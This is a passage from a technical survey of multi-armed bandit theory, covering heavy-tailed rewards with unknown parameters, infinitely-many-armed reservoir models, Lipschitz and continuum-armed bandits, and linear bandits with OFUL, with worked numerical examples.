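| 31,600 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 251,000 | 4 | 16 |

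### An algorithm that attains the trade-off

Genalti and Metelli reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with a simple method. Their learner plays the actions in turn for a fixed number of rounds, estimates each action's mean reward by the median of means, and plays the action with the highest estimate for the remaining rounds. It uses no confidence bonus, so it does not have to calculate a confidence width from u.

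The length of the exploration phase determines where the strategy lies on the trade-off. If it grows like T^β, worst-case regret grows like T^(1−βε/(1+ε)) over the allowed range of β. The balanced choice gives regret of order

u^(1/(1+ε))·K^(ε/(1+2ε))·T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)), up to logarithms.

When the rewards have finite variance and u is unknown, T^(2/3) is the best possible worst-case rate, so adapting the exploration to the rewards cannot improve it, although adapting does help when the scale of the rewards is known.

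For ε = 1, K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the learner explores for 25,045 rounds, or about 2,500 per action. It splits each action's rewards into 350 blocks of seven. Exploration lasts just as long even if one action is obviously better, and the method requires the horizon in advance.

The explicit constants are also large. With ten actions, the bound in the proof falls below the trivial limit of 2√u·T only after about 7 trillion rounds, so the theorem establishes the growth rate but does not guarantee good performance at practical horizons.

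### When ε is unknown too

The exploration length depends on ε but the estimator does not, so a learner that knows neither parameter can choose a value of ε and set the length accordingly. Genalti and Metelli recommend ε = 1. The table gives the power of T in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| True ε | ε and u known | Only ε known | Neither known, set for ε = 1 | Neither known, set for ε = 0.5 |
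|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Setting the length for ε = 0.5 helps slightly if tails are heavy but hurts more if the variance is finite, so ε = 1 is the better default unless very heavy tails are likely. No strategy can have the best entry in every row. Genalti and Metelli prove that, up to logarithmic factors, any strategy with the balanced rate at ε = 1 does no better than theirs at smaller ε.

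They also prove that no strategy's regret, divided by u^(1/(1+ε)), is sublinear uniformly over all ε between 0 and 1. They deduce this from a lower bound that links the regret at two values of ε, but it also follows from the rare-jackpot argument behind the known-parameter lower bound. Let an action give a jackpot of T with probability 1/T, so its mean is 1. The learner may well see no jackpot within the horizon, so its expected regret is at least a fixed fraction of T.

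With ε = 1/log T, which is about 0.07 for T = 1,000,000, this action satisfies the moment condition with u of only about 2.7. So for every horizon T, there is some ε for which regret relative to the scale is at least a fixed fraction of T. Giving the learner ε and u would not help, so this result reflects how weak the moment condition becomes near ε = 0. The result is consistent with the table, which keeps ε fixed as T grows.

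### Assumptions that restore the known-parameter rates

The third question of the open problem was which extra assumption makes up for not knowing ε and u. A useful assumption must limit how much of the best action's mean can come from rewards the learner has not seen.

Truncated non-positivity does this by requiring that, for the best action,

E[X·1{|X| > M}] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0.

The condition requires that, among rewards larger than M in absolute value, the negative rewards at least balance the positive ones. Huang, Dai and Huang introduced it in 2022 for losses, with the signs reversed. Under this condition, truncating the rewards cannot lower the best action's expected estimate, so the learner remains optimistic about that action without knowing the size of the truncation bias. The bonus only has to cover random error, which the learner can estimate from the variance of the remaining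 rewards.

Genalti and colleagues use this in an algorithm called AdaR-UCB. It plays the chosen action twice at each step, using one reward to set the truncation threshold and the other to estimate the mean. Its regret on a fixed problem is of order

((u/Δ)^(1/ε) + Δ/P(X ≠ 0))·log T, summed over the inferior actions.

The (u/Δ)^(1/ε) term is the rate achievable when ε and u are known. The other term arises because setting the threshold requires enough non-zero rewards. The worst-case rate also matches the one for known parameters, up to logarithmic factors and a similar extra term. Genalti and colleagues prove that the usual worst-case lower bound still holds under the assumption, so the assumption does not make the problem easier for a learner that already knows ε and u.

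The condition implies that the best action's mean cannot be positive, as setting M = 0 shows. It suits problems in which the learner tries to avoid losses, such as network delays, and the extreme outcomes are bad. If rewards have a known upper limit B, subtracting B from each reward satisfies the condition but can make u much larger.

Tamás and colleagues assume instead that every action's rewards are symmetric about their mean. A reward far above the mean is then as likely as one equally far below it, so rare gains the learner has not seen cannot raise the mean. Their learner tests each candidate mean θ by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations X_i − θ. If θ is the true mean, each flipped sample has the same distribution as the original. The learner generates m − 1 flipped samples, ranks all m samples, including the original, by their median of means, and rejects θ as too high if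 the original is among the r lowest.

Suppose an action has given rewards of 2, 3 and 4. For θ = 10, the deviations are −8, −7 and −6, and the original signs give the lowest average of the eight possible sign patterns. If 10 were the true mean, this would happen with probability 1/8. With ten rewards that all lie below θ, the probability would be 1/1,024.

The learner's optimistic value for an action is the highest θ it does not reject. It rejects the true mean with probability exactly r/m, at any sample size and however heavy the tails. Do and Nguyen report that this method's regret is of order log² T on a fixed problem. The assumption fails for many rewards of practical interest, such as the revenue from a product recommendation, which is usually zero and occasionally large.

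### Visibility

Both assumptions exclude the Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed rewards. Do and Nguyen propose a condition called visibility that admits it. Choose any set E of rewards, and imagine that the learner has seen only rewards in E. Let

- p be the probability that a reward falls outside E;
- b = E[(X − μ)·1{X ∉ E}], which for small p is roughly how far the mean falls if the rewards outside E never appear;
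- v = (1 − p)·Var(X | X ∈ E), a measure of the spread of the rewards in E.

The best action is visible with constants a and q if

b ≤ a·√(p·v) for every E with 0 < p ≤ q.

After about 1/p trials, the learner may well have seen no reward outside E. In that case, the average of its observed rewards has a standard error of about √(p·v). Visibility requires the unseen part of the mean to be at most a times this standard error, so a confidence interval based on the observed spread can also cover the unseen part. Unlike truncated non-positivity, visibility does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale.

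If rewards follow a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, their mean is 3 and their variance is infinite. Hiding all rewards above 100 gives p = 1/1,000. The hidden part of the mean is then 0.297 and the standard error is 0.140, a ratio of 2.1. Hiding only rewards above 10,000 gives 0.030 and 0.017, a ratio of 1.8. As the cut-off rises, both quantities shrink and their ratio approaches √3, or about 1.73. Do and Nguyen prove that, with a of about 48 and q = 1/2,313, the condition holds for every possible hidden set.

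An action whose reward is 100 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise violates the condition for any q of at least 1/1,000. If the rewards of 100 are hidden, only zeros remain. The standard error is then 0 while the hidden part of the mean is about 0.1, so no value of a is large enough. If the other rewards were 1 or −1 with equal probability instead of 0, the standard error would be 0.032 and a = 3.2 would be enough.

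A smaller q also admits the original action, because then no hidden set is rare enough to count. But the learner must start by trying every action often enough to see rewards that occur with probability q. When T = 1,000,000 and q is just below 1/1,000, Do and Nguyen's algorithm starts with about 664,000 trials of each action.

The algorithm, VT-UCB, uses a separate pilot sample to find each action's median. It discards roughly the 24 log T rewards farthest from that median, averages the rest, and adds a bonus proportional to (1 + a) times a width based on their spread. If the best action is visible with constants a and q, VT-UCB tries an inferior action at most

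log T · [40 + 50/q + (4000(1 + a)σ/Δ)^((1+ε)/ε)]

times on average, where σ = (E|X − μ|^(1+ε))^(1/(1+ε)) for that inferior action. The bound holds for every ε at which σ is finite, and the learner needs to know neither ε nor σ. Apart from constants and the term in q, this is the known-parameter rate. The best action itself needs only a finite mean.

Do and Nguyen also prove a converse. Suppose that whenever the best action's reward is constant, a strategy takes an inferior action whose rewards have standard deviation σ at most log T·[C₀ + (C₁σ/Δ)²] times. If a distribution violates visibility with a = 4C₁ and q = min{1/2, 1/(8C₀)}, then the strategy's regret grows as a power of T on some problem where the best action has that reward distribution.

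To prove this, they remove the hidden rewards from the distribution, which lowers its mean, and add an action that always pays an amount halfway between the old and new means. The strategy can try the lower-mean version only a limited number of times, too few to rule out the original. Visibility is therefore sufficient and necessary for guarantees of this form, up to the values of the constants.

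| Assumption | Applies to | Learner must know | Regret on a fixed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated non-positivity | The best action | Nothing | Known-parameter rate plus a forced-exploration term |
| Symmetry | Every action | Nothing | Order log² T |
| Visibility | The best action | a, q and T | Known-parameter rate, with large constants |

Every symmetric distribution with a finite mean is visible with a = √(3/2) and q = 1/4. VT-UCB therefore improves log² T to log T and needs only the best action's rewards to be symmetric. Some truncated non-positive distributions are not visible under the definition above, but a variant that measures rewards from zero covers them.

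The learner still has to choose a and q. Every distribution with finite variance is visible for some pair of constants, so the assumption is informative only if the learner knows them. The action at the start of this section, which gives a reward of 200 with probability 1/100, is visible with a = 0 and any q below 1/100, so the same argument shows that no strategy has logarithmic regret on all visible problems when the constants are unknown. A learner can gradually raise a and lower q, which makes regret on each fixed problem grow only slightly faster than log T. Its worst-case regret is then almost linear, by Genalti and Metelli's trade-off.

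VT-UCB is also far from practical at ordinary horizons. Do and Nguyen tested it on two normal actions with means of 3 and 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 20,000 rounds its average regret was 2,866, barely better than the 3,000 from playing both actions equally often. Ordinary UCB, given the correct variance, had a regret of 53. At such horizons, robust UCB is likely to do better than VT-UCB if the user can justify even a loose bound on the variance.

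## Deciding how many actions to try when actions are unrelated

When actions are unrelated and outnumber the rounds, the learner can only try a random sample of them. The sample has to be large enough to contain a good action but small enough for the learner to find that action in time. The right size depends on how common good actions are.

### The reservoir model

The standard model has infinitely many actions, each with a mean reward drawn independently from a fixed distribution called the reservoir. In every round, the learner either tries a new action or repeats an earlier one. Untried actions are interchangeable, so the learner's only decision about them is whether to try another.

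Any distribution on the real line can serve as a reservoir. Pilliat (2025) describes it with a function λ(η), the mean reward that separates the best fraction η of actions from the rest. If means are uniform on [0, 1], then λ(0.01) = 0.99. If means have no upper limit, λ(η) grows without bound as η approaches 0, but it is finite for every η above 0.

*Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Audibert and Munos, 2008) divides exploration into discovery (trying new actions) and sampling (replaying known ones to estimate their means more precisely). Each round spent on one is unavailable for the other. A learner that tries only ten actions can sort them quickly, but the best may be mediocre, whereas a thousand actions probably include an excellent one that may take most of the horizon to identify.

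The model suits problems in which the learner knows nothing about an action before trying it. In *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) list hiring, drilling for oil and drug screening as applications, but warn that candidate molecules may be neither interchangeable nor independent. In such cases, the model leaves out information the learner could use.

### Successes and failures with a uniform reservoir

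Berry and colleagues study success-or-failure rewards, with each action's success probability drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Since the best possible probability is 1, regret is the expected number of failures.

The simplest strategy switches to a new action after every failure. Its regret is about T/ln T, or 1,086 for T = 10,000, because it abandons even excellent actions after one failure. A better strategy switches after every failure until some action gives √T successes in a row, then plays that action for the remaining rounds. For T = 10,000, a new action gives 100 successes in a row with probability 1/101. The learner therefore tries about 100 actions and fails once with almost all of them. The action it settles on fails about once in 102 rounds on average, which adds nearly 100 failures over the remaining rounds. The total is about 200 failures, or 2√T.

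No strategy can have regret much below √(2T), which is 141 here. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (Chan and Hu, 2018) explains this bound with an idealised learner that finds out an action's exact success probability at its first failure. The learner accepts the action if its failure probability is at most ζ and otherwise draws a new one. It draws about 1/ζ actions, failing once on each, and the accepted action then fails at an average rate of ζ/2. The failures total 1/ζ + Tζ/2, which reaches its minimum of √(2T) at ζ = √(2/T).

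*Two-Target Algorithms for Infinite-Armed Bandits with Bernoulli Rewards* (Bonald and Proutiere, 2013) gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this bound. For T = 10,000, one version drops an action that has fewer than 17 successes before its first failure, or fewer than 707 before its tenth. The first test removes poor actions after few trials, and the second checks the remaining actions more carefully.

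Berry and colleagues also discuss a strategy by Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross that leaves the i-th action only after i failures in a row. This strategy achieves the highest possible long-run success rate for every reservoir. But with a uniform reservoir and 500 rounds, it succeeds only 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the best strategies of Berry and colleagues.

### β-regularity

For other reservoirs, what matters is how many actions have means close to the top. Let μ* be the top of the reservoir, meaning the smallest number that no action's mean exceeds. The reservoir is β-regular if there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that

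c₁·x^β ≤ P(μ > μ* − x) ≤ c₂·x^β for all small x > 0.

The uniform reservoir has β = 1. A larger β means near-best actions are rarer. Ignoring constants, the chance that a new action is within 0.1 of the top is 10% for β = 1, 1% for β = 2 and 0.001% for β = 5. The learner needs about x^(−β) draws to find an action within x of the top.

Wang and colleagues show how a problem's geometry can determine β. If each action is a random point in a d-dimensional cube and the mean reward falls off quadratically around a single peak, then β = d/2. Choosing ten continuous settings at random therefore gives β = 5.

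The condition measures how far each mean lies below μ*, so μ* must be finite. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, assume bounded means for this reason. They also note that β-regularity puts the reservoir in the Weibull class of extreme-value theory, the study of the largest of many random draws. Normal and Pareto reservoirs belong to the other two classes, Gumbel and Fréchet respectively, so no choice of β makes a guarantee of this kind apply to them.

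A finite upper limit μ* on mean reward is not sufficient either. If P(μ > μ* − x) = exp(−1/x), the chance that a randomly drawn action has a mean within x of μ* falls faster than any power of x as x approaches 0. That chance is about 1 in 22,000 for x = 0.1 and about 10^(−43) for x = 0.01.

### Choosing the sample size

Wang and colleagues choose K actions at random and run a version of UCB on them. For rewards in [0, 1] and β of at least 1, the regret has two parts:

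- The best of the K actions falls short of the top by about K^(−1/β), which costs T·K^(−1/β) over the horizon.
- Finding the best of the K actions costs about K, up to logarithms.

The two parts are equal when K = T^(β/(1+β)), and the regret is then of the same order, up to logarithms.

| β | Sample size for T = 10,000 | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | T^0.50 |
| 2 | 464 | T^0.67 |
| 5 | 2,154 | T^0.83 |

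The lower bound matches because a learner with lower regret would have to spend most rounds on an action within a small multiple of T^(−1/(1+β)) of the top. Finding such an action takes on the order of T^(β/(1+β)) draws, and most of those draws are ordinary actions, each of which adds a constant amount of regret.

If β is below 1, so many actions are nearly tied for the best that telling them apart becomes the main source of regret. Wang and colleagues use only T^(β/2) actions and prove regret of about √T. They leave open whether this rate can be improved in general, but it falls to T^(β/(1+β)) if the highest mean reward is exactly 1, the largest possible reward. An action with a mean near 1 must have little variance, so a bonus based on the estimated variance lets the learner recognise it quickly.

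Wang and colleagues show that the UCB bonus can also be much smaller than usual, with its square growing like log log t instead of log t. This works because if the learner wrongly drops one good action, the sample usually contains others that are almost as good.

Trying only a random subset of actions also helps greedy learners, which use no exploration bonus. In simulations by Bayati and colleagues with Gaussian rewards and uniformly distributed means, a greedy learner restricted to T^(2/3) randomly chosen actions had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when those methods also used a random subset. With so many actions, at least one near-best action is likely to avoid the low early rewards that would make a greedy learner abandon it.

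For success-or-failure rewards and β = 1, Bayati and colleagues prove that the greedy method has regret of about √T if it uses √T actions. For more general rewards, their bound is about T^(2/3) under a mild additional condition. Running the greedy method on a random subset is therefore sensible when actions far outnumber √T and good ones are fairly common, even though the method's general guarantee is weaker than UCB's.

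### Setting a target instead of a sample size

Chan and Hu's method sets a target for the mean and draws new actions until one appears to meet it. They describe rewards as non-negative losses, so lower is better and the best possible mean is 0. The learner keeps playing an action while a lower confidence bound on its mean loss is at or below the target ζ. Otherwise it draws a new action. The confidence bound is the larger of

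average loss / b and average loss − c·s/√n,

where n is the number of plays, s is the standard deviation of the observed losses, and b and c grow very slowly with T. In their simulations, b and c are both log log T, or about 2.2 for T = 10,000. The left-hand expression removes very poor actions after a few plays, while the other removes an action only once the evidence against it is statistically clear.

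The best target satisfies

E[max(ζ − μ, 0)] = λ/T,

where λ is the average size of a new action's first non-zero loss. For success-or-failure rewards and a uniform reservoir, λ = 1 and ζ = √(2/T), as in the idealised calculation. For β-regular reservoirs and under conditions on the losses, Chan and Hu prove that regret is close to Tζ for large T, and that no method can improve even the constant.

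One of these conditions requires that, for actions with a small mean loss, the probability of a non-zero loss is at least a constant multiple of that mean. Without it, a bad action could give zero loss in almost every round and then one enormous loss, which is the rare-jackpot problem with losses instead of rewards.

If the reservoir is unknown, the learner can use its total loss so far, divided by T, as the target. This target starts low, which encourages exploration, and rises towards the right level because the smallest achievable regret is about Tζ. This method does not attain the best constant because, when a good action appears early, the learner cannot tell whether it got lucky or good actions are common.

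### When mean rewards change

In Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, an adversary can change an action's mean after the learner has drawn it. The reservoir is β-regular, and the top is 1. If there are L changes and β is at least 1, regret is at most of order

(L + 1)^(1/(1+β))·T^(β/(1+β)),

up to logarithms. With β = 1 and T = 10,000, eight changes raise this expression from 100 to 300. A similar bound depends on the total size of the changes instead of their number, so many tiny changes need not do much harm.

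The learner does not need to know L. Because the top is 1, it can estimate its regret by adding up 1 minus each reward. If this sum grows faster than it would with stable rewards, the learner discards its sample and draws a new one. A learner that does not know the top cannot use this test, because low rewards might mean that the reservoir is poor. If means have no upper limit, the sum cannot be calculated at all.

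### Simple regret

Sometimes only the final choice matters, for example when a laboratory tests many compounds and then develops one. Simple regret is the difference between μ* and the mean of the action that the learner finally chooses, so poor rewards during the search do not count.

Carpentier and Valko prove that the best achievable simple regret is of order T^(−1/2) for β below 2 and T^(−1/β) for β above 2, up to logarithms. Their algorithm tries on the order of T^(β/2) actions when β is below 2, and almost T when β is above 2. For β = 2 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, simple regret is about 0.01, whereas a learner that minimises total regret loses about 0.05 per round on average because it must limit how many poor actions it tries.

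Carpentier and Valko's method can also estimate β from the data. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, do not assume β-regularity. Their learner plays n actions once each and discards the worse half. It repeats this with the remaining actions, doubling the plays per action at each stage, until one is left. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten stages of 1,024 plays. Many good actions are discarded after one unlucky reward, but the average quality of the remaining actions tends to rise.

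The method works for a reservoir of any shape if its means have a finite upper limit, the reward noise is sub-Gaussian, and actions with higher means tend to have higher observed averages. The number of plays needed to come within a given distance of that limit still depends on the reservoir.

### Quantile goals

If nothing is known about the reservoir, the learner cannot guarantee coming close to μ* within any fixed number of rounds, because near-best actions may be arbitrarily rare. The learner can instead aim for a quantile, such as the best 1% of actions. A sample of 299 actions contains at least one of these with probability 95%, whatever the shape of the reservoir.

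Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, make this goal precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return an action whose mean is at least λ(η) − ε. Here η is the chosen top fraction, and ε is an allowed shortfall, unrelated to the tail exponent. Both tolerances are necessary:

- Without η, the learner might have to search indefinitely for an extremely rare action.
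- Without ε, it might spend almost all its rounds on actions just below the quantile, which are hard to distinguish from those just above it.

In Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm reaches this goal after an expected number of plays of order

log(1/η)·log(1/δ)/(η·ε²).

This is within a factor of log(1/η) of the lower bound. Earlier methods had a factor of log²(1/δ) because they needed both a larger sample, to make sure it contained a good action, and more plays of each action, to identify the good one. Gong and Sellke first estimate the value of the quantile and then test new actions one at a time until one passes.

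Quantile goals can still require many plays. For the best 1% of actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 30,000 plays, ignoring constants. Most of these plays are needed because rewards are noisy. If rewards are noiseless, playing each of the 299 actions once is enough, even with ε = 0.

Quantile regret compares the learner's total reward with T·λ(η) instead of T·μ*. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam report that an algorithm by Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan has quantile regret that grows more slowly than T for every reservoir. The definition makes sense even if means have no upper limit, although Gong and Sellke's guarantees assume means between 0 and 1. If the means were unbounded, the learner would also need to know something about the scale and tails of the reward noise.

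### How the reservoir's upper tail changes the answer

A noiseless example shows how much the reservoir alone matters. The learner sees an action's exact mean after one play, so it never has to play an action again just to learn about it. Suppose it tries m actions once each and then plays the best of them for the remaining T − m rounds. Its expected total reward is

m·(average mean in the reservoir) + (T − m)·(expected best mean among m draws).

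Suppose first that the means are uniform on [0, 1]. The expected best of m draws is m/(m + 1), so regret is m/2 + (T − m)/(m + 1), which is smallest when m is about √(2T). For T = 10,000, m is then about 141, or 1.4% of the rounds, and the regret is about 140. David and Shimkin (2015), in *Refined Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Deterministic Rewards*, analyse the same rule for general reservoirs that are bounded above and prove that it achieves the best possible order of regret under a condition on the tail. Their formula gives m = 101 here, which would raise the regret only to about 148.

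For standard normal means, the expected best of m draws is roughly √(2 ln m). The best m then satisfies

(T − m)/m = 2 ln m,

which gives about 700 actions, or 7% of the rounds. Using exact expected maxima instead of the approximation gives about 840, or 8.4%. The difference between these two sample sizes changes the expected total reward by only about 0.2%.

Now suppose the means follow a Pareto distribution, with P(μ > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. If a is greater than 1, the expected best of m draws is approximately proportional to m^(1/a). Maximising (T − m)·m^(1/a) gives

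m = T/(1 + a).

The learner should spend about a third of all rounds trying new actions when a = 2, and 40% when a = 1.5. If a is 1 or less, a single new action has an infinite expected reward, so the calculation no longer works.

| Reservoir | Best m for T = 10,000 | Share of rounds | Share for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 141 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Standard normal | About 840 | 8.4% | About 5% |
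| Pareto, a = 2 | About 3,400 | 34% | 33% |

As the horizon grows, the share of rounds spent exploring falls towards zero for the uniform and normal reservoirs. It falls very slowly for the normal reservoir, where it is still about 2% at a trillion rounds. For the Pareto reservoir, the share stays constant.

The difference comes from how much a larger sample raises the expected best mean. With the uniform reservoir, doubling the sample roughly halves the remaining distance to the maximum, so further doublings soon add little. With the normal reservoir, going from 500 to 1,000 draws raises the expected best mean only from about 3.04 to 3.24. With the Pareto reservoir and a = 2, every doubling multiplies it by about 1.41.

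Choosing the sample size for the wrong reservoir can therefore greatly reduce the expected total reward. With Pareto means and a = 2, a learner that tries 141 actions has an expected total reward of about 208,000, compared with about 689,000 for the best sample size.

Regret against the supremum would not show this difference, because it is infinite for every m with the normal and Pareto reservoirs. Quantile regret is finite, but its benchmark is too low in the Pareto example. The best 1% of actions have means of at least 10, so the benchmark is 10, while a learner with the best sample size earns about 69 per round on average. A learner could therefore explore far too little and still beat the benchmark easily.

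The learner can improve on a fixed m by stopping early when it finds a very good action. With the uniform reservoir and T = 10,000, it can stop at the first action with a mean above 0.99. With this rule, it tries 100 actions on average and has regret of about 100 instead of 140.

This exposes a gap in Berry and colleagues' proof of the √(2T) bound. They use the fixed-sample calculation and average over the number of actions tried, as if that number did not depend on the rewards. If this were valid, the bound would also apply to noiseless rewards, where a learner can do better than the bound by stopping early. The bound is still correct for success-or-failure rewards, because the learner cannot tell that an action is imperfect until it fails, which loses a full unit of reward.

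With the Pareto reservoir, the learner must still explore extensively even if it can stop early. For a = 2, the best rule is to stop exploring once the highest mean found exceeds about 1 + √r, where r is the number of rounds left. Under this rule, the learner explores for about 40% of a long horizon on average. If only the largest reward counted, as under an extreme-value objective, it would explore in every round.

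Bounded rewards can also require endless exploration if the learner has no fixed horizon and does not discount future rewards. With the uniform reservoir, a learner that settles permanently on an action with a mean of 0.99 loses 0.01 in every later round, so its regret grows linearly. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a new action whenever the number tried falls below t^(β/(1+β)) in round t, for β of at least 1. For β = 1, the learner has tried about 100 actions by round 10,000, when it is adding one about every 200 rounds, and about 1,000 by round 1,000,000, when it is adding one about every 2,000 rounds. This keeps regret at the same order as with a known horizon, up to logarithmic factors.

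If future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, however, an optimal learner has a positive probability of staying with its current action forever, according to a result by Banks and Sundaram that Berry and colleagues cite. At some point, the possible gain from a better action is worth less than the immediate reward lost by looking for it.

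## Using structure that links the actions

If related actions have related mean rewards, trying one action gives information about others. For example, a website with thousands of adverts can use the results of one advert for running shoes to estimate how well similar adverts are likely to do. Regret then depends on how much the learner has to find out about the rewards as a whole, rather than on the number of actions. The best-studied structures are smoothness, linearity and kernels. The standard forms of all three include assumptions that keep the mean rewards bounded.

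### Smoothness

In the continuum-armed bandit, which Rajeev Agrawal introduced in 1995, an action is a number in an interval, such as a price. The mean reward is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant L,

|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all actions x and y.

Agrawal's method estimated the whole mean-reward function from trials at roughly evenly spaced points, and its regret was of order T^(3/4). Kleinberg, in *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem* (2004), observed that this wastes trials, because the learner needs an accurate estimate only near the best action. He proposed a simpler method for actions in [0, 1]. The learner considers only the K points 1/K, 2/K, …, 1 and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. Its regret has two parts:

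- The best action lies within 1/K of one of the points, so ignoring all other actions costs at most L/K per round, or LT/K in total.
- Finding the best of the K points costs about √(KT), up to logarithms.

With L = 1, the parts are equal when K = T^(1/3), and the regret is of order T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, the learner uses 100 points, and each part is about 10,000.

The method does not use the similarity between neighbouring points' rewards, yet no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Suppose the mean reward is the same everywhere except for a small bump of width and height h. Detecting the bump takes about 1/h² trials inside it, and it could be in any of 1/h places, so the search takes about 1/h³ rounds, or 1,000,000 when h = 0.01. A learner with a horizon of T = 1,000,000 rounds probably misses the bump in a large share of them and loses about 0.01 each time, so its regret is of order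 10,000, or T^(2/3). Kleinberg's proof nests ever smaller bumps inside each other so that a single problem is hard at infinitely many horizons.

The version of his theorem for random costs also requires the costs to be light-tailed. His stated condition bounds the exponential moments of the costs themselves, which would force every action's mean cost to be 0, so he must have meant to bound the exponential moments of the costs' deviations from their means.

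In d dimensions, the same argument gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). With ten continuous settings and T = 1,000,000, this is about 316,000, so smoothness alone helps little when there are many settings.

**Unbounded intervals.** On [0, 1], a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most L, so mean rewards are bounded. On an interval of length M, the learner needs M times as many points for the same spacing, and regret is of order M^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which exceeds the trivial limit of T once M is larger than T.

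The argument fails when the actions are the whole real line, even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the mean reward is 0 except on one interval of length 1, where it rises to 1/2 in the middle. Choose this interval at random from 10 million non-overlapping ones. In 1,000,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 10% chance of visiting it, so its expected regret is at least 450,000.

*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) proves that a single sublinear regret rate can hold for all Lipschitz problems on a given set of actions, with a constant that may depend on the problem, if and only if the completion of the set is compact. The completion is compact when, for every distance h > 0, finitely many regions of width h cover the set. This condition is necessary even if the learner also sees the rewards of any finite number of other actions after each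 round.

This result still allows learning on the real line. A learner that slowly widens its search can bring its average regret per round to zero on each fixed problem, but this may take arbitrarily long. The result also depends on the choice of distance. If the learner knows that rewards level off in a particular way for very large actions, it can treat those actions as close together, and the line may then behave like a bounded interval.

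Kleinberg and colleagues also give a zooming algorithm, which does better on easier problems. Each action the learner has tried represents all actions within a radius equal to its confidence width. The learner plays the most promising of these actions, so their widths shrink fastest. When this leaves part of the action set uncovered, the learner adds a new action there. The tried actions therefore end up close together near the best actions and sparse elsewhere.

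The regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where the zooming dimension z measures how many small regions are needed to cover the near-best actions. The learner doesn't need to be given z. If the mean reward falls in proportion to the distance from a single peak, z = 0 and regret is about √T. If it falls quadratically, as it does around a typical smooth peak, z = d/2. With ten settings (d = 10), the rate is then T^0.86 instead of T^0.92.

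*X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) achieves regret of about √T for quadratic peaks too, in any dimension, with a tree that splits promising regions into smaller ones. The improvement comes from knowing the shape of the peak. Actions at distance 0.1 from a quadratic peak lose only about 0.01, so a region of width 0.1 is small enough to find an action within about 0.01 of the best. The constant in front of √T can still grow quickly with the dimension d. *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that not knowing how smooth the function is increases regret by a power of T.

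### Linear rewards

In a linear bandit, each action is a known vector x of d features, and its mean reward is ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of the features weighted by an unknown vector θ. The learner only has to estimate the d entries of θ, however many actions there are.

The standard algorithm, OFUL (optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), estimates θ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero. It surrounds the estimate θ̂ with a confidence ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions the learner has tried often and wide in others. It then plays the action with the highest mean reward under any θ in the ellipsoid, which is the action that maximises

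⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V = λI + the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over past rounds s.

Here λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has played the action (1, 0) 99 times. The square root is then 0.1 for (1, 0), 1 for the untried action (0, 1), and about 0.61 for (0.8, 0.6). An action's bonus therefore depends on how much the learner has learned about it from past trials.

Regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, for any set of actions that satisfies the norm bounds below. For n actions, more careful methods achieve √(dT log n). With a million products, 20 features and a million rounds, these rates are 20,000 and about 16,600. The rate for unrelated actions, √(KT), is 1,000,000, which is uninformative because it equals the number of rounds.

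The width β depends on two norm bounds as well as the noise level. If all actions have length at most A and θ has length at most S, a valid choice is

β = σ√(d·log((1 + TA²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ.

Together, A and S limit every mean reward to AS in absolute value. If θ were nonzero and the learner could choose vectors of any length, mean rewards would have no upper limit.

The term S√λ compensates for the pull towards zero. For example, if a single action has x = 1 and a mean reward of 100, and there is no noise, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives an estimate of 96 after 24 trials, which is 4 too low. With S = 100, the term allows for an error of 20. With S = 1, it allows for only 0.2, so the confidence interval misses the true value unless the noise term is large enough to cover the difference.

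*Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) shows experimentally that OFUL can fail when S is wrong, and proposes two algorithms that do not need S. One of them uses ordinary least squares, which does not pull the estimate towards zero, so the algorithm does not have to compensate for that pull. According to *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025), several earlier methods that did not need a tight bound on θ instead required all actions to have bounded rewards.

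### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Kernel methods allow curved reward functions while keeping most of the linear theory. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two actions are. It corresponds to an often infinite list of features for each action, and the mean reward is linear in those features. The usual assumption is that the weights have a norm of at most B.

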